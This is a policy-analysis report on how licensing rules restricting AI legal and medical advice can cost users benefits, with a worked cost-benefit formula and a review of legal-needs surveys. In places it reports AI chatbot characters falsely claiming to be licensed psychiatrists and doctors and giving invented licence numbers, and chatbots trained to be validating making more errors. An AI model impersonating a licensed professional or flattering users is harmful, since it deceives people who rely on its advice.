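# Measuring the benefits lost when regulators restrict AI advice in law and other professions

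## Who may give professional advice, and how AI assistants are being restricted

Occupational licensing reserves certain kinds of work for people who hold a government licence. In the United States, the states do most of this licensing. To practise, doctors, lawyers, psychologists and nurses must generally complete training, pass exams and satisfy a licensing body that they are fit to do so. Much of what these professions sell is advice, so licensing law also determines who may tell a sick person whether to go to hospital, or a tenant how to answer an eviction notice.

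These laws keep some people from acting on bad advice, but they leave others with no advice at all, usually because a licensed professional costs more than they can pay. The forgone benefit of a rule is how much better those people's outcomes would have been if the restricted source of advice had been available. Restrictions on human helpers have long raised this issue. AI assistants, meaning conversational systems such as ChatGPT that answer a person's questions about their own situation, have made it much larger because they will answer almost anyone at almost no cost. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, cites two studies that found writing flagged as AI-generated in over 18 percent of court filings by people representing themselves, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release.

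### What the laws prohibit, and who enforces them

Some licensing rules are title protections, which the California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) describes as reserving words, initials and titles for people who have demonstrated competence. Others are practice restrictions, which limit who may do the work, whatever they call themselves. A neighbour who says she is not a lawyer and then drafts a tenant's court papers has not misused a title, but she may still have broken a practice restriction.

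US states prohibit the unauthorized practice of law (UPL), broadly meaning legal advice or representation given without a licence, but they define it differently. Under the Utah Legislature's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Amendments* (2026), a person without a licence may not practise law or claim to be qualified to do so. The statute uses a court rule's definition of practising law, which centres on applying the law to a particular person's facts.

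Enforcement differs by state and profession. Until 2026, Utah relied on civil suits by the board that runs the state bar to enforce its statute on the unauthorized practice of law (UPL). In New York, it is a crime to practise medicine or any of a dozen or so other professions without a licence. In Pennsylvania, the Department of State enforces medical licensing and can ask a court to stop an offender. UPL laws let people represent themselves, but Kalish points out that they don't exempt an unlicensed friend who does the lawyer's part for them.

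### Protecting clients and protecting incomes

The usual justification for these restrictions is that clients cannot judge advice in time. A patient finds out that a diagnosis was wrong when the illness gets worse, and a tenant finds out about a missed deadline when the judge orders the eviction. Licensing lets the state check competence beforehand. In *Robb v. Smith*, an 1841 case that Kalish recounts, the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a brief signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent and described the licensing statute as protection against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) gave a similar reason for reserving medical titles, saying that someone who falsely uses a title patients trust can exploit them.

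Critics answer that requiring a licence also limits how many people may sell a service, which lets those sellers charge more. Their argument has some historical support. In 1842 New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise law, and Indiana's 1851 constitution gave the same right to every voter. In the late 1800s corporations began doing legal work without lawyers and became powerful competitors to them. In 1917 Illinois banned corporations from selling legal services.

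Professions still help to write these rules. According to a floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025), the California Medical Association and a trade union, SEIU California, were the source of a bill against AI systems that pose as health professionals. When Illinois restricted AI therapy, the state's announcement, IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), presented the law as protecting patients "while also protecting the jobs" of providers.

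A rule that raises a profession's income may also protect clients. The California bill is an example, since patients lose nothing useful when software stops falsely claiming to have a medical licence. A profession's financial motive is a reason to ask for evidence about a rule's outcomes, but it doesn't show whether the rule is good.

### Information and advice

Most unauthorized practice of law (UPL) rules let nonlawyers give legal information but not legal advice. Suppose a tenant writes: "My landlord's notice says I owe $1,800 and must pay in three days or leave. I paid $600 of that last week. What should I do?"

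An answer limited to information would include only statements that are equally true for other tenants in the area. It would explain what such a notice is and where to find the court's forms. It would also say that a landlord generally needs a court order before removing anyone, and that tenants who receive court papers have a fixed number of days to reply. It might add that in some states a notice is invalid if it demands more than the tenant owes.

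An answer that gives advice would apply those rules to this tenant. The tenant owes $1,200, so the notice overstates the debt by $600, which is a defence because the tenant's state requires the exact sum. The advice would be not to move out and, if the landlord sues, to file an answer before the deadline, raise the faulty notice and attach the receipt for the tenant's payment.

The tenant asked for the advice, and if it's right, it helps her more than the information would. It can also hurt her more, because she will act on it. If her state actually tolerates such errors, she may stay, lose the case, and end up with an eviction on her record. With only the information, she has to notice the defence herself, and many people in her position won't.

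A person at a court help desk can give legal information and stop before it becomes advice. This is harder for an AI assistant, because the user supplies the facts and any answer that responds to them starts to look like advice. In *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, the law firm Perkins Coie expected the boundary between general information and professional guidance to be complex and to depend heavily on the facts of each exchange. An operator who wants to be safe therefore has to keep its assistant well short of that boundary.

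### Four ways to restrict an AI assistant

The mildest restriction extends title protection to software. The California Legislature's *Health care professions* (2025), usually called AB 489, prohibits terms, letters or phrases in an AI system's advertising or functioning that imply that a licensed human is providing the care or advice. Licensing boards enforce it, and each use of a prohibited term counts as a separate violation. An assistant that discloses that it is an AI may still discuss a patient's symptoms.

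Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters, after state investigators found a character that claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and supplied an invalid licence number. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, then chose or created doctor characters on other sites and described hypothetical symptoms to them. Characters on five other sites gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when prompted. Because the reporter sought out doctor characters, the test shows how easily these systems will pose as doctors but doesn't measure how often ordinary users are deceived.

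Civil liability for the advice itself goes much further. The best-known attempt to impose it is New York's Senate Bill S7263, which Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced in April 2025. The original text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), barred the proprietor of a chatbot from letting it provide "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would amount to unlicensed practice if a natural person gave it. Anyone harmed could sue for actual damages, plus legal fees if the violation was wilful. Telling users that they were talking to a machine was no defence.

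Gonzalez (2026) argued in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* that because a person who impersonates a doctor and makes someone ill faces criminal liability, chatbots should be held to the same standard. A committee of lawyers backed her bill in the New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026), but did not speak for the whole association. The Business Council of New York State opposed the bill in *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* (2026) but supported the aim of stopping fraudulent impersonation.

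The bill's title referred to chatbots "impersonating" professionals, but Oliver Roberts, a law professor who also runs an AI company, pointed out in Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) that the bill's text imposed liability without requiring any false claim. Roberts expected providers to disable anything close to legal help, which would most hurt people who already struggle to afford a lawyer. Roberts was wrong, however, to read the exemption for developers who license their technology to others as covering ChatGPT, because OpenAI operates ChatGPT itself and would have been a proprietor under the bill's definition. If a tenants' charity had built its own assistant on OpenAI's model, the exemption would have applied to OpenAI, and the charity would have been liable.

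The prediction about disabled features rests on the operator paying for errors while collecting very little of the benefit. In a hypothetical case, an operator earns 10 cents per legal question, and one answer in 10,000 leads to a $5,000 judgment against it. Over 10,000 questions, the operator earns $1,000 and pays out $5,000, so it closes the service. It would do so even if users gained an average of $20 per question after counting the bad answer, or $200,000 in total.

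On 26 May 2026 the New York Senate amended S7263 into a title-protection bill much like California's. The replacement text of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) drops both the "substantive response" wording and the private right to sue. An operator would break the new rule by knowingly letting a chatbot "impersonate an actual or fictitious practitioner of a covered profession". Only the attorney general could enforce the rule, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, and an operator would not be liable if a user deliberately bypassed its safeguards.

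S7263 is not law in either form. LegiScan's *NY S07263* records that the bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026 and lists no floor vote. The legislature adjourned that week, and MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* does not include the bill among its AI measures. New York's two-year session ends in December, so supporters will probably have to reintroduce it in 2027. Descriptions of S7263 as a ban on AI legal advice are out of date, because its sponsors have abandoned that text.

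In November 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a separate bill that would have required generative AI platforms to warn users that their output may be inaccurate. She objected that the bill covered artistic as well as factual content and might violate federal free-speech protections (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). A law that penalizes substantive answers would likely face a stronger free-speech objection.

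An outright ban applies whether or not anyone has been harmed, so an AI answer can be unlawful even if it is accurate, free and clearly labelled. Illinois, for example, prohibits the use of AI for therapeutic decisions, and *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists six other states with bans.

The remaining route is to prosecute under UPL law. Under Utah's HB 260, the 2026 statute quoted earlier, enforcement no longer depends on the bar's board. A judge may strike an unlicensed person's filings and must award the costs they caused. The board may still sue, and can now seek up to $10,000 for a fund that compensates clients of dishonest lawyers. An injured client may sue for damages and recovers legal fees if they win. Prosecutors may also bring charges. Unauthorized practice is a class A misdemeanor, but it becomes a third-degree felony if the offender falsely claims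 a licence, has a previous conviction, significantly impairs a client's legal right, or causes a client to lose more than $1,000, which is often less than a month's rent.

The Act appears to have taken effect on 23 March 2026, when the governor signed it, although some summaries, including PRIA's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Amendments*, give the date as 6 May. Under its own terms, the Act takes effect on signature if two-thirds of the members elected to each chamber approved it, which means 50 of 75 representatives and 20 of 29 senators. The final votes were 71 to 1 and 25 to 2.

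HB 260 never mentions AI or software, but it replaces "an individual" with "a person" in the central prohibition, and in legal drafting "person" ordinarily includes companies. So a Utah prosecutor could try to charge the company behind an AI assistant, and a client could try to sue it. The Act leaves the courts to decide whether a company practises law when its software answers a tenant's question. It also preserves the Utah Supreme Court's power to regulate legal practice, including by letting approved providers work outside the normal rules.

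### Why one kind of error is easier to see

A state can err by allowing advice that hurts people or by blocking advice that would have helped them, and the two errors leave different evidence.

When bad advice does harm, there is often a transcript, a named company and a person who can describe what happened. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a Florida pastor's allegation that inaccurate answers from ChatGPT led to a delay in seeking care until a massive pulmonary embolism occurred. A court can examine that allegation, and a legislator can repeat it at a hearing. States are also creating ways to collect more complaints. The Shapiro Administration in Pennsylvania has set up a form, a hotline and an email address for reporting chatbots that may be practising without a licence, and the amended New York bill would require the attorney general to run a complaints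 website.

Neither channel covers a tenant whose assistant declined to answer. She might not know she had anything to report. If she never learned that an overstated notice could be a defence, she would think she lost her home because she owed rent, and no transcript would show what advice she missed.

Better record-keeping would not fully solve this, because the loss can't be traced to individual people. Suppose that 30 of every 100 tenants keep their homes without advice and 40 would keep them with it. The rule then causes ten tenants to lose their homes. But 70 tenants lose in total, and nobody can tell which ten would have won with advice. Each of the 70 can say only that advice might have helped. Researchers can find the number, though not the individuals, if someone has compared tenants who received advice with tenants who did not.

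Some harm from bad advice also goes unseen, because some people never discover that the advice was wrong and many who do never complain. Still, a regulator who receives only complaints will see some of the harm and none of the lost benefit, and so will tend to restrict too much, even after reading every complaint carefully. This prediction about incentives doesn't show that any particular restriction is a mistake. A rule that blocks mostly bad advice sacrifices little benefit, even if the regulator can't see the loss.

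When a state restricts a source of advice, how much benefit do people lose, and how does that compare with the harm the restriction prevents? What evidence on both should a state have before it restricts AI assistants? Measuring the benefit and the harm requires estimating what the same people would have done, and how they would have fared, if the rule had been different.

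## How to calculate what a restriction costs

Economists call what would have happened under the other rule the counterfactual. Once researchers have estimated it, the rest is arithmetic.

*The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising spending and regulation, tells officials to compare each option with "business as usual", the outcome they expect if the proposal does not go ahead. If a state wants to ban an assistant its residents already use, business as usual includes the assistant, whereas if it wants to lift an old ban on nonlawyers, business as usual includes the ban. In both cases the state compares outcomes with and without the restriction, so only the sign of the result changes.

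### The loss formula

The calculation starts with the number of people who would use the assistant (N), the chance and average value of a gain from using it, and the chance (h) and average cost of a harm. It also includes the share of people who would turn to each alternative under the restriction, and what that alternative would be worth to them. Every dollar figure is relative to how the person would have fared with no help. The calculation should also count any harm that users' actions cause third parties, such as the people they sue.

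**Loss = N × (average outcome with the assistant − average outcome under the restriction) − third-party harm avoided**

Here is an invented example. None of its numbers is an estimate of how any real assistant performs.

Suppose 10,000 people would use an AI legal assistant. Of these, 30 percent would gain $600 each, 3 percent would lose $2,000 each, and the rest would neither gain nor lose. The average gain per person is (0.30 × $600) − (0.03 × $2,000) = $180 − $60 = $120.

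Now the state bans the assistant, and the same 10,000 people split up:

| Under the ban | Share | Average outcome | Share × outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find other help | 20% | $200 | $40 |
| Get nothing | 60% | $0 | $0 |
| Use the assistant anyway | 20% | $120 | $24 |
| Everyone | 100% | | $64 |

The ban costs $120 − $64 = $56 a person, or $560,000 in total, before counting any harm to third parties.

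The $560,000 total already subtracts the harm the ban prevents. The ban stops 8,000 people from using the assistant. Of these, 240 would have lost $2,000 each, so the ban saves them $480,000. Another 2,400 would have gained $600 each, so it costs them $1,440,000. The 2,000 people who find other help recover $400,000 in total. Subtracting $480,000 and $400,000 from $1,440,000 leaves $560,000.

If 10,000 new people needed help every year, the loss would be about $4.7 million over ten years, the period the UK government uses for regulations, at its discount rate of 3.5 percent. This calculation treats the assistant as no better in year ten than in year one, which is unrealistic for AI, so estimates like this go out of date whenever the product changes much.

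### The break-even harm rate

How often would the assistant have to hurt people before the ban was worth it? The people who use it anyway fare the same under both rules, so they drop out. The ban changes outcomes only for the other 80 percent, and the help they find averages $40 ÷ 0.8 = $50 each. The ban therefore breaks even when the assistant is also worth $50 on average:

$180 − ($2,000 × h) = $50, so h = $130 ÷ $2,000 = 6.5 percent.

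This is the break-even harm rate. The UK government calls such a figure a switching value and requires officials to calculate switching values for their preferred option.

At a harm rate of 9 percent, the assistant would be worth nothing on average ($180 − $180). Between 6.5 and 9 percent, it would do more good than harm, but the ban would still be right because it would push enough people towards better help. So a restriction's defenders can justify it by showing that enough people would find better help without the assistant, even if the assistant isn't harmful on balance.

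The example assumes that people who evade the ban do as well as before, but they might do worse, for instance by switching to an obscure foreign assistant with fewer safeguards. If their average fell from $120 to $60, the ban would cost $68 a person instead of $56.

### Harm to third parties

The ban in the example stops 8,000 uses. If each use cost other people $70, the ban would avoid $560,000 of third-party harm and its cost would be zero. The harm would average $70 per use if, for example, one use in every 100 led to a lawsuit that nobody would otherwise have brought, and each lawsuit cost the court and the person sued $7,000 in total.

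Users have little reason to consider how their legal decisions affect others. Shavell (1997), in *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive*, pointed out that people deciding whether to sue ignore both the legal costs they impose on others and the benefit others get from deterrence. If landlords learn that tenants now contest overstated notices, they may stop sending them, which would also benefit tenants who have never used an assistant. Third-party harm can therefore be negative, meaning that other people gain overall.

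US federal courts provide some evidence of the extra work that AI advice may create for courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that self-represented cases rose from a steady 11 percent of non-prisoner civil cases to 16.8 percent in fiscal year 2025. By the second quarter of 2025, these cases were producing 158 percent more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI chatbots. A docket entry is an item in a case's official record, such as a motion or an order. Entries per case had risen by 38 percent, which implies that the number of such cases per court had risen by about 87 percent.

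Over the same period, settlements reached within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to over 900, and dismissals by judges rose from roughly 1,200 to over 2,500. The formula counts a settlement as both a gain for the person who sued and a cost to the person who paid, while a dismissal mostly adds cost.

Defendants pay lawyers too. Employment suits filed by people without lawyers rose by 49 percent in 2025, according to a count by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, reported in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026).

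The evidence doesn't justify attributing all of this to AI assistants. Shah and Levy say they can't identify a causal effect because everyone got access to the chatbots at once. Docket entries also rose by 23 percent in cases where the parties had lawyers, perhaps because lawyers use AI too, and a ban on consumer assistants wouldn't affect lawyers' tools. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found a similar rise in self-represented plaintiffs but estimated that only 13.9 percent of the complaints they wrote without a standard form had AI-style drafting. That estimate would miss anyone who took an assistant's advice but wrote the complaint in their own words.

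Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy ignored other causes, such as the economy, and blamed people for using the one resource they can afford. The point about the economy looks weak, since the share of self-represented cases barely moved during the Great Recession. The point about blame is stronger, but it applies more to the word "burden" than to the arithmetic. A well-founded suit takes up a judge's time just as a bad one does, so the formula counts that time as a cost without implying that anyone did something wrong. It counts what the plaintiff wins as a benefit.

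Money that only changes hands is harder to count. When a tenant avoids paying $600 she never owed, her landlord is $600 poorer. The UK government calls this an economic transfer. It cancels out in the total, and officials report it separately when they show who gained and who lost. If every gain and loss in the invented example were a transfer between tenants and landlords, the $560,000 would drop out of the social total, leaving only effects such as court time, legal fees and deterrence. Many people will find that absurd, because a legislature that gave tenants the right to an accurate notice has already decided who should have the money. An analyst can reasonably publish both totals, but if she counts the landlord's $600 as third-party harm, she must also count it as the tenant's gain.

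### Which inputs matter most

The table below changes one input of the invented example at a time and holds the rest fixed, with third-party harm at zero. When a share under the ban changes, the share who get nothing makes up the difference. A negative loss means the ban does more good than harm.

| Input | Value in the example | Loss if halved | Loss if doubled | Value at which the loss is zero |
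| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users (N) | 10,000 | $280,000 | $1,120,000 | none |
| Share who gain | 30% | −$160,000 | $2,000,000 | 18.3% |
| Size of the gain | $600 | −$160,000 | $2,000,000 | $367 |
| Share harmed (h) | 3% | $800,000 | $80,000 | 6.5% |
| Cost of the harm | $2,000 | $800,000 | $80,000 | $4,333 |
| Share who find other help | 20% | $760,000 | $160,000 | 48% |
| Value of other help | $200 | $760,000 | $160,000 | $480 |
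| Share who use it anyway | 20% | $680,000 | $320,000 | 67% |

The share of users who gain and the size of the gain matter most, because halving either one would justify the ban and no other halving or doubling in the table would. The number of users matters least for the decision, because it changes the size of the loss but not its sign.

Halving and doubling each input treats them all as equally uncertain, which is unlikely to be true. Someone might know the share of people who gain to within a few percentage points but have almost no idea of the harm rate. Each extra point on the harm rate reduces the loss from the ban by $160,000, so a ban that costs $560,000 at a 3 percent harm rate would save $560,000 at 10 percent. Later sections cover the real harm rates and how to decide when they are this uncertain.

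More than one input can also be wrong at the same time. If only 20 percent of users gained, the ban would still cost $80,000, and if 5 percent were harmed, it would still cost $240,000. If both were true, the ban would save $240,000. A mediocre assistant would probably help fewer users and harm more of them, so testing one input at a time makes the conclusion look more certain than it is.

Rare disasters are also easy to miss. Suppose one use in 10,000 leads to a $500,000 loss, perhaps because a parent follows bad advice and loses custody of a child. That adds $50 of harm to the average use and cuts the cost of the ban from $560,000 to $160,000. A trial with 500 users would have a 95 percent chance of containing no such case.

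Finally, the formula counts a dollar lost through bad advice the same as a dollar never gained, which not everyone accepts. *When is using AI the rational choice* (2025) simulated clinicians reading medical images with AI help and added a penalty for diseases they missed with the AI but would have caught alone. Using the AI was a losing choice on average when the penalty was 30 units, but the benefits outweighed the penalty when it was cut to 15 for an AI that explained its answers. If harm counts double in the invented example, the break-even harm rate falls from 6.5 to 3.25 percent, and the ban comes close to breaking even at the assumed rate of 3 percent.

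I would be wary of carrying that penalty over to legal advice without argument, though.

Part of it represents the risk that someone accuses the clinician of leaving a medical judgement to a machine. A tenant who asks an assistant about her own home doesn't face that risk. The regulator who allowed the assistant might, but the accusation would harm the regulator, not tenants.

### Two common mistakes

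Banning the assistant doesn't give its users a lawyer, though critics of AI advice often compare the assistant with a good one. Suppose a good lawyer would have been worth $900 to each of the 10,000 users, compared with $120 for the assistant. If lawyers were the only other help available, the ban would break even only if about 11 percent of all users hired one.

Comparing an assistant with a lawyer does matter for people whom the assistant draws away from one. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes a survey of 3,287 people by JUSTICE, a British law reform charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab. Among people with a recent legal dispute, 33.9 percent of chatbot users had also sought a solicitor's advice, compared with 44.6 percent of everyone else. Even if chatbots caused the whole gap, which the survey can't show, they would have diverted about one user in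 nine, and a lawyer would still be the wrong comparison for the other eight.

Supporters of AI advice can make the reverse error by comparing the assistant with no help at all. Only 6 percent of the chatbot users JUSTICE surveyed relied on the chatbot alone, and the average user drew on 3.7 sources of help. For most of them, the assistant's value is what it added to the other sources, which may be much less than its value to someone with no other help.

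The other common mistake is to count every unmet legal need as a benefit lost to the restriction. An unmet legal need is a legal problem for which a person got no help or not enough, as defined by the survey. Many people with an unmet need would never use an AI assistant, and many who did would gain nothing from it. In the JUSTICE survey, 1,428 people reported a dispute and 233 of them had used a chatbot for it, so setting N to 1,428 would inflate the loss about sixfold. The error grows if the analyst also assumes that everyone gains. Suppose the 10,000 users in the invented example came from 60,000 people with unmet needs. Multiplying 60,000 by $600 gives $36 million, more than 60 times the correct answer.

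### What money values leave out

Some omissions from the calculation, such as time saved, are easy to correct. People surveyed for *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) often expected AI legal advice to save them time. If an assistant saved each user two hours, valued at $15 an hour, its average value would rise from $120 to $150 and the cost of the ban from $560,000 to $800,000.

Stress is harder to price. Some of the people who shared their chats with JUSTICE were frightened of going to court or losing a job. One was being chased by a bailiff over council tax and asked for a phone script. The formula gives that script no value unless it changed what the person paid. If a tenant gets a hearing by filing her answer in time and then loses, the formula gives the hearing no value either, though she may have cared a great deal about telling a judge her side. But JUSTICE warned that chatbots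 trained to be friendly and validating seem to make more mistakes, so some of the comfort may come with a higher harm rate.

Dignity can also count against the assistant, because some people think a human should judge a legal problem and would feel slighted if a machine were the only help on offer. The respondents in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* named 17 kinds of risk and eight kinds of benefit, but these counts don't show whether the risks are larger than the benefits. Respondents' hopes were concentrated on a few benefits, while their worries were spread over more kinds of risk.

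Leaving these things out of the total in effect values them at zero. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* criticized the US Environmental Protection Agency for this after the agency stopped putting money values on some health effects. The agency's analysis of a loosened rule then showed savings for businesses but no figure for the illness and early deaths that a stricter rule would have prevented.

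The UK government suggests working backwards instead. Suppose the harm rate in the invented example were 8 percent and the ban saved $240,000. Reassurance and being heard would have to be worth $30 per use to reverse that result. A legislator can judge whether a calmer week before a court date is worth $30 to a tenant, even if no economist can measure that value.

An average also doesn't show who bears the loss. Robinson, a Harvard specialist in benefit-cost analysis, noted in *Guidance Is Not Enough* (2025) that US federal agencies often don't analyze who gains and who loses, although their guidance calls for it. The UK government lets officials give more weight to money that goes to poorer people. The weight is the national median income divided by the group's median income, raised to the power of 1.3. If the users in the invented example had half the national median income, each of their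 dollars would count as about $2.46. The ban's cost would rise to about $1.4 million, and harm to third parties on median incomes would have to reach about $172 per use, instead of $70, to offset that cost.

The assumption that users of AI assistants are poorer than average needs checking. The chatbot users in the JUSTICE survey were younger than other people with legal disputes, and more likely to be male and to have a job. If their median income were 25 percent above the national median, the weight would be about 0.75 and the ban's cost would fall to about $419,000.

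## What civil legal needs surveys measure

*The Justice Gap* (2022), which Slosar wrote for the Legal Services Corporation (LSC), reported that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92 percent of the civil legal problems that substantially affected them over a year. Congress created the LSC in 1974 to fund civil legal aid. The way researchers produce this figure makes it unsuitable for measuring the benefit lost to restrictions, though it is an obvious starting point for anyone who wants to know how many people go without advice.

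### How researchers run a legal needs survey

Civil legal needs surveys start with a sample of people. The Legal Services Corporation (LSC), for example, hired NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, which surveyed 5,308 adults online or by phone between October and December 2021. They were members of AmeriSpeak, NORC's nationally representative survey panel. Of these, 2,003 lived in households at or below 125 percent of the federal poverty level, the usual income limit for LSC-funded legal aid. In 2022 that limit was $34,688 for a family of four.

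NORC then asked respondents which of 81 listed problems they or anyone in their household had faced in the past 12 months. The list describes events, such as a landlord failing to make repairs, a creditor harassing someone or an insurer not covering needed care, so people can report a problem without first deciding whether it is a legal one.

A survey's format affects its results. The American Bar Foundation's *State of the Art in Civil Legal Needs Surveys* (2025), a review of 30 years of these surveys, describes a 2019 South African survey in which people had to pick a broad area of law before they could report a specific problem. Only 12 percent reported any problem in the past two years, compared with the usual 30 to 60 percent.

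NORC then asked how much each problem that respondents had faced themselves had hurt their household: severely, very much, moderately, slightly or not at all. LSC calls a problem "substantial" if the answer was "severely" or "very much", and leaves it out of the help figures if the answer was "not at all". The choice of threshold greatly affects the results. In a 2021 Statistics Canada survey, 34 percent of people had faced a legal problem in the previous three years, but only 18 percent had faced one they considered serious and hard to fix.

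NORC also asked what people did about each problem and whether they had talked to a lawyer or other legal professional. If they had not, NORC asked why. If they had, it asked what kind of help they wanted and whether they got as much as they wanted. People with more than ten problems answered for ten of them, and NORC gave priority to problems involving housing, family, disability or veterans.

Finally, LSC applies a rule to decide which needs went unmet:

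**Justice gap = (problems for which the person sought no legal help + problems for which they sought it but got less than they wanted) ÷ all problems that affected them at least slightly**

The rule is broad enough to include problems that were quickly resolved. If a tenant's heating fails in January and the landlord fixes it two days after she complains, her problem counts toward the 92 percent as long as those two days affected her "very much" and she never called a lawyer. The case of a tenant who fought an eviction alone and lost counts too.

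Under this rule, legal help means help from a lawyer or other legal professional. If an AI assistant gave a tenant the right answer and she kept her home, LSC would still count her need as unmet. The 92 percent figure would therefore barely change even if AI assistants worked perfectly. It also describes a time before they were widely available, because NORC finished its interviews almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

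### What the Justice Gap study found

In the past year, 74 percent of low-income households had at least one civil legal problem, 39 percent had five or more, and 20 percent had ten or more. Half had a consumer problem, such as medical debt or a disconnected utility, and about a third had a housing problem. These figures count problems faced by anyone in the household. The figures on seriousness and on seeking help count only problems the respondent personally faced, and 38 percent of low-income adults had faced a substantial one.

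Households with one civil legal problem often have others. Of the households that had faced eviction or fallen behind on rent, 81 percent had at least five other problems. A count of problems will therefore be much larger than a count of people, and the two are not interchangeable.

People sought legal help for 25 percent of their substantial problems, and for 66 percent of those they didn't get all the help they wanted. This is enough to reconstruct the headline figure:

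75% + (25% × 66%) = 75% + 16.5% = 91.5%

The result matches the published 92 percent apart from rounding. So about four-fifths of the justice gap consists of problems for which nobody asked a lawyer for help, and the rest consists of problems for which people asked and got too little.

Among people who didn't seek legal help for at least one problem, 46 percent gave worry about the cost as a reason. This is a share of people, not of problems. Someone who ignored four problems because they seemed minor, and a fifth because lawyers are expensive, counts as citing cost. The share of problems that people didn't take to a lawyer because of cost could therefore be lower than 46 percent, but we can't tell from the published figure by how much.

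LSC has not published a newer national survey. Its April 2026 press release, *LSC says $2 billion needed*, still cites the 92 percent figure as its most recent finding. In July 2026 LSC was looking for a communications firm for a "2027 Justice Gap Initiative" (*Doing Business with LSC*), so a new study is probably due in 2027. That depends on LSC surviving, since the White House has proposed ending its grants.

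The 2022 study's figure of 92 percent is higher than the 86 percent in LSC's 2017 study, but this does not show that the justice gap widened. LSC changed the questions and the way it chose problems for follow-up, and the 92 percent covers only substantial problems, while the 86 percent covers problems with any effect. Legal Services Corporation's *The 2022 Justice Gap Study* (2022) warns readers not to compare the precise figures.

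For a 2024 study, California's state bar and NORC surveyed more than 6,000 residents. Almost 75 percent of households reported a legal problem in the past year, about the same as in LSC's national sample. According to Law360's *More Californians Face Legal Issues, But Get Less Help*, residents sought legal help for 18 percent of their problems, down from 32 percent in 2019. Behaviour alone seems unlikely to have changed that much in five years, so some of the drop may come from differences between the 2019 and 2024 surveys.

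### How the definition of "unmet" changes the figure

HiiL, a justice research institute in The Hague, and IAALS, a legal reform institute at the University of Denver, surveyed 10,058 Americans of all incomes about the previous four years and published the results in 2021. Sixty-six percent had faced a legal problem, and 23 percent had used a lawyer. HiiL and IAALS looked at how problems ended rather than whether a lawyer was involved. Montague's *New Study Reveals the Full Extent of the Access to Justice Crisis* reports that Americans have 260 million legal problems a year, and that 120 million of them, or 46 percent, are never resolved or end in a way that people think unfair. That share is half of LSC's figure.

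Guidance from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the Open Society Foundations, a grant-maker, instead starts from whether the person could have handled the problem without support. If they could, they had no legal need, however serious the problem was. Someone has an unmet need only if they needed support and effective support wasn't available.

The Law Society, which represents solicitors, and the Legal Services Board, which oversees legal regulators, commissioned the first survey in England and Wales to use this guidance. The polling firm YouGov ran it in 2019 with 28,663 people. The American Bar Foundation reports that 53 percent of people with a dispute thought they needed legal expertise to resolve it. The survey does not count the other 47 percent as having an unmet need, though LSC would have counted most of them if they had not spoken to a lawyer. The need was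 unmet in 31 percent of disputes, usually because the person got no professional help, and sometimes because the matter took too long or the help was inadequate.

Even this figure depends on the denominator. Unmet needs were 31 percent of all disputes but 58 percent (31 ÷ 53) of disputes in which someone thought they needed expertise.

The latest survey for England and Wales, from late 2023, produced a similar result. The Legal Services Board's *Online survey of individuals’ handling of legal issues in England and Wales* reports 17,668 online responses and 500 offline ones. Two-thirds of adults had faced a legal issue in the past four years. Almost a third of them did not have it adequately resolved, according to New Law Journal's *Legal needs not being met* (2024), which is about 22 percent of all adults.

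These surveys cover different countries, periods and income groups, so the definition of "unmet" isn't the only reason their results differ. LSC's 2017 survey allows a cleaner comparison because both figures come from the same respondents. By LSC's definition, they got inadequate or no legal help with 86 percent of their problems, but they got some kind of help, whether online, from a lawyer or from someone else, with about 60 percent.

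| Survey | Whose problems | What counts as unmet | Unmet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSC, 2021 | Low-income Americans, substantial problems | No legal help, or less than the person wanted | 92% |
| LSC, 2017 | Low-income Americans | No legal help, or not enough | 86% |
| LSC, 2017 | Low-income Americans | No help of any kind | about 40% |
| HiiL and IAALS, 2021 | Americans of all incomes | Not resolved, or ended unfairly in the person's view | 46% |
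| England and Wales, 2019 | Adults with a dispute | Needed expertise, and got none, too little or too late | 31% |

The HiiL and IAALS definition is the most useful of these for measuring lost benefits because it concerns outcomes, but it doesn't show whether advice would have changed those outcomes.

### Why an unmet need may not be a lost benefit

Many problems end without a lawyer. CLEO Connect's *Justice Needs and Satisfaction in the United States of America 2021*, which covers the HiiL and IAALS survey, reports that people had completely resolved 49 percent of their problems and that only 23 percent of people had used a lawyer. The share resolved ranged from 80 percent for traffic problems to 30 percent for immigration problems. Advice has a smaller benefit when a problem would have ended well without it, though it can still speed up the resolution.

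A problem reported as resolved may have ended badly. In South Africa, some people said they had resolved a dispute by moving away from it. A tenant who gives up her home because of an invalid eviction notice might truthfully tell an interviewer that the dispute is over.

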